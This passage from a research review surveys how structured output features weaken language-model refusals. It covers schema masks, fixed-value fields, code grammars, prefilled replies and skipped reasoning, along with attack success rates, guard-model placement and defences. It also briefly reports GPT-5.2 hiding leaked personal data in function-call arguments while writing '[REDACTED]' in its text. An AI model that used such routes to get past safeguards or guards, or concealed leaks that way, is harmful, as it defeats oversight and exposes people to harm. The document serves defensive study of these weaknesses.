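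Some software inserts fixed text without having the model generate it. Red Hat said in 2025 that vLLM's developers were working on this shortcut, which they call jump decoding. Guidance, another constrained-decoding system, already had a version of it. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that Guidance took a median of 6.37 milliseconds per token on a collection of function-call schemas, compared with 15.40 for the same model without constraints. With this shortcut, the client supplies the text in a fixed-value field, even though it appears in the model's reply. That text still affects what comes next, because the model generates each later token based on everything already in the reply, including the client's text.

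Many real schemas have a field with several permitted values, such as "low", "medium" and "high". The model's relative preferences still affect which value it picks, but it can refuse only if one of the values amounts to a refusal. A developer can make refusal possible by adding "cannot answer" to the list, so that the mask permits it.

The mask can also block the token that ends the reply. In Alpay and Senturk's definitions, the end token is allowed only when the text so far is a complete valid reply. A model that has opened a brace can't stop until it has filled in every required field, though it can leave a text field empty if the schema permits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* that this affects defences such as circuit breakers, which train a model to break off when it starts on something harmful. Under a client's grammar, the model has to continue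 with garbled text instead of stopping cleanly. The reply can still hit the length limit and end mid-field, because the mask guarantees valid text only for replies that finish.

A mask also checks only whether a valid reply is still possible, not how likely the model was to write one. Alpay and Senturk give an example in which the only valid replies are "a" and "ba". Their model starts with "b" 40% of the time, but then continues with "a" only 1% of the time. If we let the model write freely and kept only the valid replies, "ba" would make up 0.004 / 0.064, or about 6% of them. Under masking, it makes up 40%, because the mask allows the "b" and then forces the "a". The distortion is larger in a toy case from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), where 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, but masking gives one of them a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

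So constraining the output isn't equivalent to asking repeatedly until the model happens to produce valid JSON. Masking can keep the model on a path that it would almost always have abandoned, and if the request is harmful, it might have abandoned that path by refusing. None of the attack studies below measures how much this effect adds to the attacks' success rates.

### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

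A developer can also write "reply in JSON" in the prompt. This applies no mask, so the model can answer with a plain refusal or get the format slightly wrong. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows a typical error, where a model wraps its JSON in Markdown code-block markers. Enforced decoding would rule out those markers from the first token unless the schema allowed them.

Geng and colleagues tested prompting alone and enforced formats on a benchmark of about 10,000 real-world schemas. Replies fitted the schema least often with prompting alone, which is why developers like enforcement. But because prompting doesn't guarantee the format, the model can also drop it and refuse.

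Enforcement varies between systems. In Geng and colleagues' comparison of six systems, the best supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The commercial ones, from OpenAI and Gemini, supported fewer schemas than most of the open-source ones but very reliably followed the ones they did support. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of schemas requested in the prompt, left out vendors' structured-output services because how strictly those services enforce a schema differs by vendor and version. A result from one service may therefore not hold on another, even with the same schema.

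Format can weaken refusals even without a token mask. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options and no option to refuse. They tested 14 models with ordinary prompts that left the models free to refuse in plain words, first asking open questions and then using formats that pressed the model harder to choose. When the prompt asked the model to pick an option and explain why, an average of 53.4% of replies in Chinese and 51.7% in English contained concrete harmful detail, compared with about 5% for the open questions.

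On a looser measure, which also counts replies that argue for one of the harmful options, each model's highest rate in any format in Chinese was 1.7% for GPT-5, 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When Chen and colleagues added an explicit option to refuse, the rate fell sharply for several of the stronger models, often to almost zero.

Unlike a schema, a multiple-choice question supplies harmful ideas in its options, and the model only has to elaborate on them. Still, making a request look like a form to fill in can by itself make a refusal less likely. An experiment that compares an enforced schema with a plain chat request therefore measures the combined effect of the form-like appearance and the mask.

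### Fixed-value fields on hosted models

Zhang and colleagues tested enforced schemas as a channel for harmful requests. In their simpler method, the user message was harmless and the schema contained the request in fixed-value fields, which constrained decoding copied into the model's reply. The model then continued in an ordinary text field. They tested this method on three hosted models with five benchmarks of harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the replies. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained specific, usable harmful content.

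The method succeeded on 95.8% of requests on average when no guard read the schema. The table gives the unweighted mean over the five benchmarks, with the lowest and highest benchmark results in brackets.

| Model | Plain request | Request in fixed-value fields, no schema guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% (1–34%) | 99% (96–100%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% (2–44%) | 98% (96–100%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% (6–46%) | 90% (81–96%) |

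The baseline depends heavily on the benchmark. GPT-4o complied with about 1% of the plain requests from AdvBench and 34% of those from SORRY-Bench, which covers a wider range of topics. With fixed-value fields, the success rates for the two OpenAI models varied little between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, including five smaller open ones, on AdvBench alone, and the success rate was at least 95.8% for each.

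These figures don't isolate the effect of the mask. Compared with a plain request, the method moves the request out of the user message, places client-written text in the model's reply, and blocks refusals in the usual form. Any of these changes could account for much of the increase. The main results don't include a run in which the model saw the same schema as ordinary text without enforcement, which would have helped to separate their effects.

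The provider's filters also complicate the comparison. About 94% of GPT-4o's 520 replies to the plain AdvBench requests were short, nearly identical refusals. Zhang and colleagues think an external filter replaced the model's output with these refusals. If so, the schema got past both that filter and the model. But a model that had learned a stock apology would produce much the same replies, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the text alone which explanation is right.

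The second method split the request between the user message and the schema, so that neither part looked harmful by itself. Without a schema guard, it succeeded on average on 94% of requests with GPT-5, 95% with gpt-oss-120b, 98% with DeepSeek-R1 and 99% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer and more capable models were not safer here. The method needs a fairly capable model, because the model has to put the request back together. On the small Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on only 24% of requests, while the simpler method reached 84%. The second method is weaker evidence about masks, because much of its success may come from hiding the request.

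To check whether the weakness lay in one piece of software, Zhang and colleagues repeated the simpler attack on Llama-3.1-8B with two serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, and two grammar engines, XGrammar and Outlines. The attack worked consistently in every combination. Its success rate was slightly lower with Outlines, which sometimes produced empty replies or strings of spaces that counted as failures. We would expect this consistency if the effect comes from masking in general, since any correct engine should compute the same masks. But the test covered only one model, and the software can matter more for some models than for others. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studied accuracy on harmless tasks, found that results held across vLLM and SGLang for Qwen models but differed between the two for the small model SmolLM2.

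Zhang and colleagues left out Anthropic's models because, they wrote, Anthropic's public API had no interface for enforcing a JSON schema. The API now has one, so their study leaves a gap in the evidence about a feature that clients can use.

### Refusal probabilities in Phi-3.5-MoE

Zhang and colleagues tested how each added part of the attack affected the refusal. They used Phi-3.5-MoE, an open model from Microsoft, because researchers can see an open model's token probabilities, whereas a hosted model returns only its reply. They sorted the most likely five-token openings into refusals, harmless openings and harmful ones.

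With a plain request, the probability of a refusal was close to 100%. An instruction to start agreeably made little difference. Requiring the reply to be in JSON cut the probability of a refusal by about half, even though the schema contained nothing harmful. Fixed-value fields eliminated direct refusals, but harmless openings remained highly probable. Harmful openings became the most likely only when Zhang and colleagues also added system text. When the reply also had to contain harmful text that a weaker model had already written, the five most likely openings were all harmful.

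The JSON result is the most interesting because the format carried no part of the attack. About half of the refusal probability survived, so the model could evidently still express a refusal in that format. This is the free-text case from the table above, in which the mask still allows a refusal but the model itself becomes less likely to produce one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tendency to refuse is weaker in structured replies because they lie outside the kind of text that safety training covered. Wu and colleagues gave the same explanation for function-call arguments. It is also related to shallow safety training, which acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply.

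The fixed-value result shows that blocking a refusal and producing harm are separate steps. After the refusals had gone, Phi-3.5-MoE still tended to give harmless answers, and it took further pressure to change that. A model better trained for structured replies might keep giving harmless answers for longer.

One case study can show that JSON alone can weaken refusals, but not how much it weakens them in other models, so the figure of one half shouldn't be applied to GPT-5 or Claude. The probabilities also cover only five tokens, so they can't be read as success rates. A reply can open harmlessly and turn harmful later, or seem to agree at first and then decline.

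### Cisco's three-way comparison

If structure alone were the problem, even an ordinary function call should raise the success rate considerably. Cisco researchers tested this in 2024, within hours of OpenAI's release of structured outputs, by sending SORRY-Bench requests to an OpenAI model through ordinary API calls, through function calls, and with a schema containing fixed-value fields.

| Condition | Attack success rate |
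|---|---|
| Ordinary API call | 12.4% |
| Function call | 15.8% |
| Schema with fixed-value fields | 52.9% |

Cisco doesn't give the number of prompts, but all three percentages fit a set of 450, with 56, 71 and 238 successes. If so, the first two differ by only 15 prompts, which could easily be chance. This counts against the view that every structured mode is weak. It also agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o rarely complied through a function call when the call was optional. The content the client puts in the structure and the amount of choice the client leaves the model seem to matter more than the structure itself.

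The refusal rate fell from 59.6% with ordinary calls to 30.2% with the fixed-value schema. OpenAI had built a way to refuse into the feature, and the schema had text fields in which a model could decline, so either could account for the remaining refusals. Harmful replies rose by about 40 percentage points while refusals fell by about 29, so lost refusals explain only part of the increase. The rest must come from requests that the model had answered harmlessly with ordinary calls, and Cisco reports that there were no such answers under the fixed-value schema.

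Zhang and colleagues got a much higher rate, 96%, with fixed-value fields on SORRY-Bench requests and GPT-4o. The two teams used different schemas and probably different judging criteria. Cisco put part of its steering text in a field description, which the model reads but no mask enforces. Zhang and colleagues put theirs in fixed values. That difference would fit the theory, but the tests differed in so many other ways that the evidence is only suggestive. Cisco called its work a preliminary audit and didn't name the model version in its post.

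### A harmless grammar for code

The cleanest test of masking would keep the prompt the same, add a grammar that contains nothing harmful, and count the refusals. Zhang, Lu and Li ran almost exactly this test in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (June 2026). They sent 502 requests for malicious programs from two benchmarks, RMCBench and MalwareBench, to ten models with and without a standard Python grammar. The prompts already asked for code, so the grammar didn't change the task and only required the reply to be valid Python.

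They used two measures, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. The first is the attack success rate, labelled "harmful content" in the table. The second is stricter and counts only code that would do what was requested. The table shows averages across the two benchmarks.

| Models | Harmful content, no grammar | Harmful content, Python grammar | Code does what was asked, no grammar | Code does what was asked, Python grammar |
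|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five locally run models | 55% | 82% | 37% | 55% |
| Five models behind APIs | 22% | 67% | 11% | 37% |
| – of which GPT-5 | 32% | 53% | 15% | 32% |
| – of which MiniMax-M2.7 | 20% | 83% | 10% | 50% |

Harmful content increased by an average of 26.9 percentage points for the local models and 45.4 for those behind APIs. The local models refused less to begin with, which left less room for an increase. The judge agreed with human raters on 87 of 100 sampled replies for the first measure and 85 for the second, so its errors are unlikely to explain increases of this size.

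They could explain some of the smaller ones. On RMCBench, LLaMA3-8B rose only from 60.3% to 63.4%. On MalwareBench, its rate of harmful content rose from 48.7% to 70.1%, but the share of replies with code that did what was asked fell from 34.0% to 27.0%. The model produced more code under the grammar, but less of it was useful to an attacker, which a single success rate would not have shown.

A code grammar can block a plain refusal, since "I cannot assist with that" is not valid Python. Zhang, Lu and Li argue that this makes natural-language refusals impossible, but a model could still put the same sentence in a Python comment or string. The increase therefore reflects both the mask and the models' failure to refuse in the ways it still allowed.

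Under the grammar, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often answered malicious requests with a Python statement that does nothing, which may be why their attack success rates were lower than those of the other API models. When Zhang, Lu and Li switched to a stricter grammar that ruled out this kind of harmless answer, the attack success rate against GPT-5 on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. If a model has learned only one safe way to respond in a given format, a client who controls the format can remove that option.

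The CodeShield defence tries to teach a model alternatives to writing harmful code. For each harmful prompt, the training data contains a written refusal, several snippets of ordinary code unrelated to the request, and a harmful program. Direct preference optimization then trains the model to prefer the refusal to the unrelated code, and the unrelated code to the harmful program. The aim is for the model to refuse when it can write prose, and to write something irrelevant and harmless when it can only write code.

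For comparison, they also trained each model on refusals and harmful programs alone, as ordinary safety training does. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the two benchmarks, first without the grammar and then with it.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% / 83% | 5% / 77% | 2% / 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% / 84% | 34% / 46% | 23% / 6% |
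| LLaMA3-8B | 54% / 67% | 10% / 47% | 5% / 8% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gives the best evidence for the training explanation. Ordinary refusal training made it refuse nearly everything in free text but barely helped once the grammar was on. In the other two models, refusals learned in prose partly carried over to code. CodeShield worked under the grammar in all three. Qwen2.5-7B became safer with the grammar than without it, because it still complied with 23% of the requests when it could write freely.

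Zhang, Lu and Li then tested a stronger attack, in which another model revised the grammar after each harmless answer to exclude that kind of answer, for up to ten rounds. The highest success rate in this test was 12.6%, for Qwen2.5-7B on RMCBench, up from 7.9% with the standard grammar. The effect on ordinary programming ability varied by model. On two standard benchmarks, the average share of problems that LLaMA3-8B solved at the first attempt fell from 53.7% to 46.9%, while the two Qwen models changed by about two percentage points, one down and one up.

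All three models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the defence has been tested only on code. It would also be awkward in a real product, because a program that receives valid but irrelevant code has no sign that the model declined, and a developer whose harmless request triggered the behaviour would probably take it for a bug. This kind of training also can't change the text of a fixed-value field, because the mask allows only one value there. It could only affect what the model writes in later fields.

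## Prefilled responses

A prefill puts the client's words directly at the start of the model's reply, whereas a fixed-value field inserts them through a schema. Prefilling doesn't restrict which tokens the model can generate next, so the model can still refuse at any point, but it has to do so in a reply that already appears to comply.

### What developers use prefill for

Most uses of prefill are mundane. If the client writes an opening brace, the model starts a JSON object without an introduction. A character's name in brackets helps the model stay in role through a long game. Both examples come from *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an Anthropic guide from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In another example, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the client begins the answer by saying that an AI assistant has none but would pick green if it had to, so Claude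 has to give reasons for a choice it didn't make.

Developers also used prefill to resume a reply that had broken off, or to add a reminder to a very long conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists avoiding unnecessary refusals as another common use. A developer whose medical reference tool kept declining ordinary questions about doses could begin the answer and let the model finish it, though the same method also works on necessary refusals.

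### Why a reply that has begun to comply tends to continue

Normally a model draws the first token of its reply from P(· | *x*), where *x* is the request. If the client has already written *k* tokens, *ŷ*₁ to *ŷ*ₖ, then, as Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, put it, the model's own first token is

*y*ₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ).

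In ordinary text, a writer who announces a list of steps usually gives them next. After such an announcement, a model trained on this text assigns a high probability to the steps and a low probability to an apology.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request one time in a thousand and, once it has started, finishes the harmful answer 60% of the time. Without a prefill, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.001 × 0.6, or 0.06%. If the client writes the compliant opening, the same model skips the step at which it would almost always have refused. The first factor becomes 1, and the probability rises to 60%.

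This account assumes that models treat a prefill like any other text, but the newest models don't always do so. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognised 9–35% of prefills that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning that they hadn't written the opening. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether they flagged the prefill, and a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. A capable model may therefore resist a prefill that contradicts what it would have said, though Claude Opus 4.5 failed to flag most of them.

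### Safety training in the first few tokens

How well a model resists a prefill depends on whether its safety training affects the later tokens of a reply or only the opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured this by comparing small, safety-trained open models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families with their base models, which had no safety training.

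Qi and colleagues first examined how models refuse, using HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies, and the safety-trained version of Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They then prefilled the base models' replies with a refusal. The base models had never learned to refuse, and without a prefill they answered most of the requests harmfully. The table shows the share of harmful replies.

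| Base model | No prefill | Prefill: "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% |

Prefilling a base model's response with the first five or six words of a refusal made it look about as safe as a safety-trained model. Base models are trained on plenty of text in which someone declines to do something and then doesn't do it, so safety training can get good results just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

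To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the same 330 requests and ran both versions of each model over them token by token. At each position *k*, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

Dₖ = Σ_*v* P_trained(*v* | *x*, *y*_{<*k*}) × log [ P_trained(*v* | *x*, *y*_{<*k*}) / P_base(*v* | *x*, *y*_{<*k*}) ].

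The sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary, and *y*_{<*k*} is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*. If training changed nothing at a position, the divergence there is zero. Suppose, to simplify, that the model can only refuse or continue. If the trained model refuses with probability 0.95 and the base model with probability 0.10, the divergence is about 2.0 (using natural logarithms). If those probabilities are 0.12 and 0.10, the divergence is about 0.002.

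In both model families, the safety-trained model's predictions diverged strongly from those of a model with no safety training over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but were close to them after that.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies have no reason to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores replies the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never gets a low score for continuing one.

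If the diagnosis is right, prefilling a few tokens should be enough to get past a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of harmful answers. Five tokens removed most of the protection, raising the attack success rate from near zero to 42%. The rate was 52% with ten tokens, 56% with 20 and 57% with 40. The 43% of attacks that still failed with 40 tokens weren't all due to resistance, since even the base model, asked directly, gave harmful answers to only 69% of these requests.

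Results from further training on harmful examples support the same conclusion. Six small training steps on 100 such examples raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed the model's predictions most at the first few positions. When Qi and colleagues trained the model to return to a refusal from partway through a harmful answer, the success rate of attacks using five prefilled tokens fell from 42% to 3%. This is the best evidence that shallowness causes the weakness rather than just accompanying it.

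The diagnosis also predicts that models will be vulnerable to fixed-value fields, which force the reply to start with the client's text. It applies less to a harmless schema with free-text fields, where the model still writes its own opening.

Llama-2-7B-Chat is an old, small model, and its exact percentages don't carry over to current models. The depth of safety training also varies with the method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did at positions 20 to 100, and it also resisted prefills better.

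### The 2026 study of open models

Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple prefills worked on early open models, but most later studies covered only a few models and a few kinds of prefill. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, of the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, tested 50 models from six providers. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

The main test set was ClearHarm, a benchmark of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each request was tested with 23 kinds of prefill, called strategies, and five variants of each, for a total of 115 attempts per request. All 23 strategies were general rather than tailored to a particular model.

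Two guard models judged the replies. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated how much each reply would help with the harmful request, from 0 to 5, and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or not. An attempt counted as a success only if the rating was at least 4 and Qwen3Guard labelled the reply harmful. Neither judge received the prefill, so neither could count the client's compliant opening as part of the model's answer.

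Struppek and colleagues report two success figures, "best" and "any". They count a strategy as successful on a request if any of its five variants works, and the "best" figure is for the strategy that succeeded on the most requests. The "any" figure includes every request for which at least one of the 115 attempts across all strategies worked. As a baseline, they sent each request 115 times with no prefill, divided the replies into 23 groups of five, and scored them the same way.

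For six recent large models, the results were as follows.

| Model | Best single strategy | Any of the 23 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 90% | near 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | over 90% | near 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | over 90% | at least 99% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | over 90% | near 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74% | near 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32% | 75% |

The baseline, measured without a prefill, shows how much of this is due to the prefill. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most consistently at baseline, so nearly all of their increase comes from the prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts without a prefill, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points on the "any" measure. Most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also had high baselines.

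Larger models were not generally safer. Within most families, the "any" figure hardly changed with size, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models it rose. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training data and safety training matter more than parameter count. We would expect this if the weakness comes from shallow training, because a larger model trained on the same kinds of examples has no more training in refusing partway through a response.

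The wording of the prefill mattered greatly. A generic phrase of agreement succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across the six models. Agreement that named the subject of the request reached 47.1%, and the best strategy, a more elaborate one, reached 73.7%. A provider that blocked only stock phrases of agreement would miss the prefills that work best. The results also show that a compliant start is not always enough to make the model comply. A vague "yes" leaves many continuations open, including harmless ones, while an opening about the specific subject leaves fewer.

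### One success in 115 attempts

A rate that counts any success among many attempts can be high even if each attempt usually fails. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% after five attempts and 68.5% after 115. Real attempts aren't independent, because a request that fails with one variant is likely to fail with a similar one. The true figures therefore rise more slowly, but Qwen3-Next Thinking still went from 32% to 75% between the two measures.

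The formula also applies to the judges' mistakes. If the two judges together mislabelled one harmless reply in a hundred at random, about two thirds of the requests would count as broken without a single harmful reply. The baseline with the same number of attempts is therefore essential, because it gives the judges as many chances to be wrong. It is still an imperfect control, because a reply that starts by complying and then trails off is harder to label than a plain refusal, so errors may be more common with prefills. Struppek and colleagues found a few mistakes in both directions when they checked by hand, but they don't think these affect the overall trends.

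With an open model, 115 attempts are easy to make, so the "any" figure is a fair estimate of what a persistent person could obtain. But that person would also have to recognise the useful reply among the failures, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful replies were factually correct. They expect most were, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. Their requests were also fairly general and needed little reasoning, so the results may not hold for difficult technical questions.

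This argument about counting changes little for most of the large models, because five attempts with one strategy already succeeded on more than 90% of the requests for four of the six.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, so a client can prefill either one. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the start of the reasoning. With DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and the Qwen3 models, the harmful content then appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, often as orderly steps or working code, and a refusal often followed in the final answer. They counted these cases as successes because a person who runs the model can read all of its output. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss the harmful content in these cases.

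By contrast, GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, usually noted in its reasoning that the request was not allowed, and then refused. When the client made it skip the reasoning, nearly all of this resistance disappeared. The table includes further tests with prefills that Struppek and colleagues tailored to one model.

| Model | Prefill | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | In the reasoning, all general strategies | 25% |
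| | In the answer, reasoning skipped, all general strategies | at least 99% |
| | Tailored to the model | 92% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | In the reasoning, best general strategy | 32% |
| | In the reasoning, all general strategies | 75% |
| | Tailored to the model | 55% |
| | Tailored, and reasoning cut short | 84% |

The 25% for GPT-OSS-120B is the lowest of these figures, even though it counts a success in any of 115 attempts. A model that can reason after an opening it didn't write evidently has a real chance to recover, but the person who runs an open model also controls whether it reasons.

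Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B less capable. Its score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, was 96.2% without a prefill and fell by between 10 and 54 percentage points with nearly all of the general strategies. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, the average drop was about 15 points. The lower capability gives some protection against harmful requests that require careful reasoning, but many require only facts. The tailored prefill also avoided most of the loss, lowering the MATH-500 score by 4.8 points.

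### Open weights and hosted APIs

A company that offers a model through an API assembles the model's input on its own servers, so it can block prefill by returning an error when the last message has the role "assistant". Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer assembles the input themselves, so the developer can't withdraw prefill after release. Users can also run the model without the outer filters, so any protection has to be in the model's trained behaviour.

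Even that protection is limited, because anyone who has the weights can alter them. Struppek and colleagues compared prefill with "abliteration", which edits a model's parameters to remove its refusals. With five plain attempts per request, abliterated versions gave harmful answers to 78% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 92% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98% for GPT-OSS-120B. Prefill with all strategies had similar success rates. In pairwise comparisons of the harmful answers, GPT-5.2 rated the prefilled answer better in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the abliterated answer better in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen models. A model that resisted every prefill would therefore still be open to anyone able to edit it or download an edited copy, but it would remove an attack that needs very little code and no change to the model.

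On hosted models, the provider decides whether to allow prefilling. Qi and colleagues pointed out in June 2024 that Anthropic's prefill feature could be misused in this way, and other researchers were already doing so. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic withdrew the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Prefilled requests now return an error on that model, all later Claude models and Claude Mythos Preview. A user's forum post, *Bug*, records the same error for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Google's cloud, apparently because a coding tool had left an assistant message at the end of a long conversation.

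Anthropic says it dropped prefill because its newer models are more capable. They follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefill no longer need it, and they are much better at refusing only when they should. Safety may also have played a part, but Anthropic doesn't say so in its advice to developers. There was also a technical obstacle, since Anthropic had never supported prefill in extended thinking mode, and thinking is always on in several of its newest models.

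Claude 4.5 models still accept prefill, but most have an end date. Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, lists 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22 January 2027 for Claude Opus 4.5. It lists none for Claude Haiku 4.5, so that may soon be the only model on Anthropic's own API that lets clients write a prefill freely.

Anthropic makes one narrow exception on the newer models. If a model declines partway through a reply for policy reasons, the API can return a credit token that lets the client retry on another model with the partial reply as a prefill. The client must send the same request from the same account within five minutes, and the prefill must match the text the API already sent, apart from trailing spaces. The exception doesn't apply if the request set an output format or forced a function call. These conditions prevent the client from writing its own opening,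 but the second model still starts from text that the first model wrote just before it was stopped.

Withdrawing prefill also leaves related channels open. Clients can still write earlier assistant messages and, on Claude Opus 5, force a function call. For developers who used prefill to enforce a format, Anthropic recommends structured outputs or a function with a fixed list of labels, which have their own weaknesses. To resume an interrupted reply, it recommends quoting the broken-off text in a user message and asking the model to continue. This is safer because the model receives the text as part of a request and can open its reply with a refusal.

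Other companies' policies on prefill may differ from Anthropic's. Struppek and colleagues say that several providers' APIs support it, but they don't name the providers. A deployer can test an API by sending a harmless request that ends with half a sentence from the assistant. If the API supports prefill, the model will finish the sentence. If the API has withdrawn prefill, it may return an error. If the model starts a fresh reply, the API has accepted the message but treated it as a completed turn.

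## What guard models detect in schemas and arguments

Function-call arguments, enforced schemas and prefills can make a model less likely to refuse. A guard model could still catch the harmful text if its input includes the string that contains it. Zhang and colleagues tested this for schemas by keeping the attack the same and varying the guard's input.

### The same attack with the guard in two places

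In Zhang and colleagues' simpler attack, the user message is harmless and the schema openly states the harmful request. They first applied a guard, JBShield, to the user message alone. This academic defence checks for signs of a jailbreak in the message and in the model's internal state as it processes the message. It made no difference on any of the nine models they tested.

JBShield works well on the attacks it was built for. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of one prompt-based attack from 65.9% to zero and that of another from 48.9% to 0.85%. When the same requests were sent through a schema, the success rates with and without JBShield were identical to the decimal place. This result reflects the guard's placement and is weak evidence about its quality.

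The same problem can occur on the output side. Cartagena and Teixeira found runs in which GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its text but put the real social security numbers and dates of birth in the function-call arguments. A guard that checked only the text would not have received the leaked data.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three guards on the schema itself, using the requests from AdvBench. Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, detected 97.7% of the attacks. OpenAI's moderation service detected 90.2%, and GPT-4o, prompted to act as an auditor, detected all of them. When Llama Guard 3 checked the schema, the attack's average success rate across three hosted models and five benchmarks fell from 95.8% to 7.9%.

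The JSON around the request did little to hide it from Llama Guard 3. The model was trained on conversations, but it could still recognise a complete harmful sentence among braces and field names. For this kind of attack, passing one more string to an existing guard mostly solves the problem.

The 97.7% figure is for AdvBench, whose requests are blunt. The share of successful attacks that Llama Guard 3 stopped, calculated from GPT-4o's attack success rates with and without the guard, ranges from 97% on AdvBench to 83% on SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories of request, and a guard with a shorter list of harms may not count all of them as harmful.

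Guards also do much worse when the wording is less direct, even in ordinary chat. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guards on 1,445 prompts covering 12 kinds of attack. Llama Guard models caught only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful prompts, though they rarely flagged harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and passed 91.2% of the harmless ones.

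Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their guards flagged ordinary schemas. Real schemas contain long lists of fixed values, such as drug names or categories of crime, which a guard might flag by mistake.

The guards did much worse on the second attack, which divided the request between the prompt and the schema. A GPT-4o auditor that read both detected 24.2% of the attacks, Llama Guard 3 detected 28.6%, and OpenAI's moderation service detected 0.2%.

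### From detection rate to guarded success

Zhang and colleagues convert detection rates into success rates with a formula:

guarded success = (1 − detection rate) × unguarded success.

Without a guard, the divided attack succeeded on 99.8% of the AdvBench requests with GPT-4o. With the GPT-4o auditor's detection rate of 24.2%, the formula gives a success rate of (1 − 0.242) × 99.8% = 75.6%. The paper prints 75.8%, which matches rounding the unguarded rate up to 100%. Its text also gives a detection rate of 18.5% for this type of auditor on the same benchmark, which would leave a success rate of 81.3%. With either detection rate, at least three quarters of the attacks got through.

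The formula assumes that the guard is equally likely to flag attacks that would have worked and attacks that would have failed. The assumption hardly matters here because almost every attack worked. Failed attacks can account for at most 0.2 percentage points of the flags, so the true figure must lie between 75.6% and 75.8%. For a weaker attack, the formula can be badly wrong because many of the flagged attempts may be ones that would have failed anyway.

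Zhang and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to complex schemas, which they think language models can't reliably audit together with a prompt. But GPT-4o was both the target and the auditor, and it processed the request well enough to carry it out almost every time, yet detected the harm about a quarter of the time when auditing. The difficulty therefore seems to be judging a request before the model has carried it out. A filter on the finished answer would not face this difficulty, because the model would already have written out the harmful content.

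### Would a filter on the answer fail too?

These guards all check the prompt, the schema or both, but not the model's answer, so the results don't show that an output classifier would fail.

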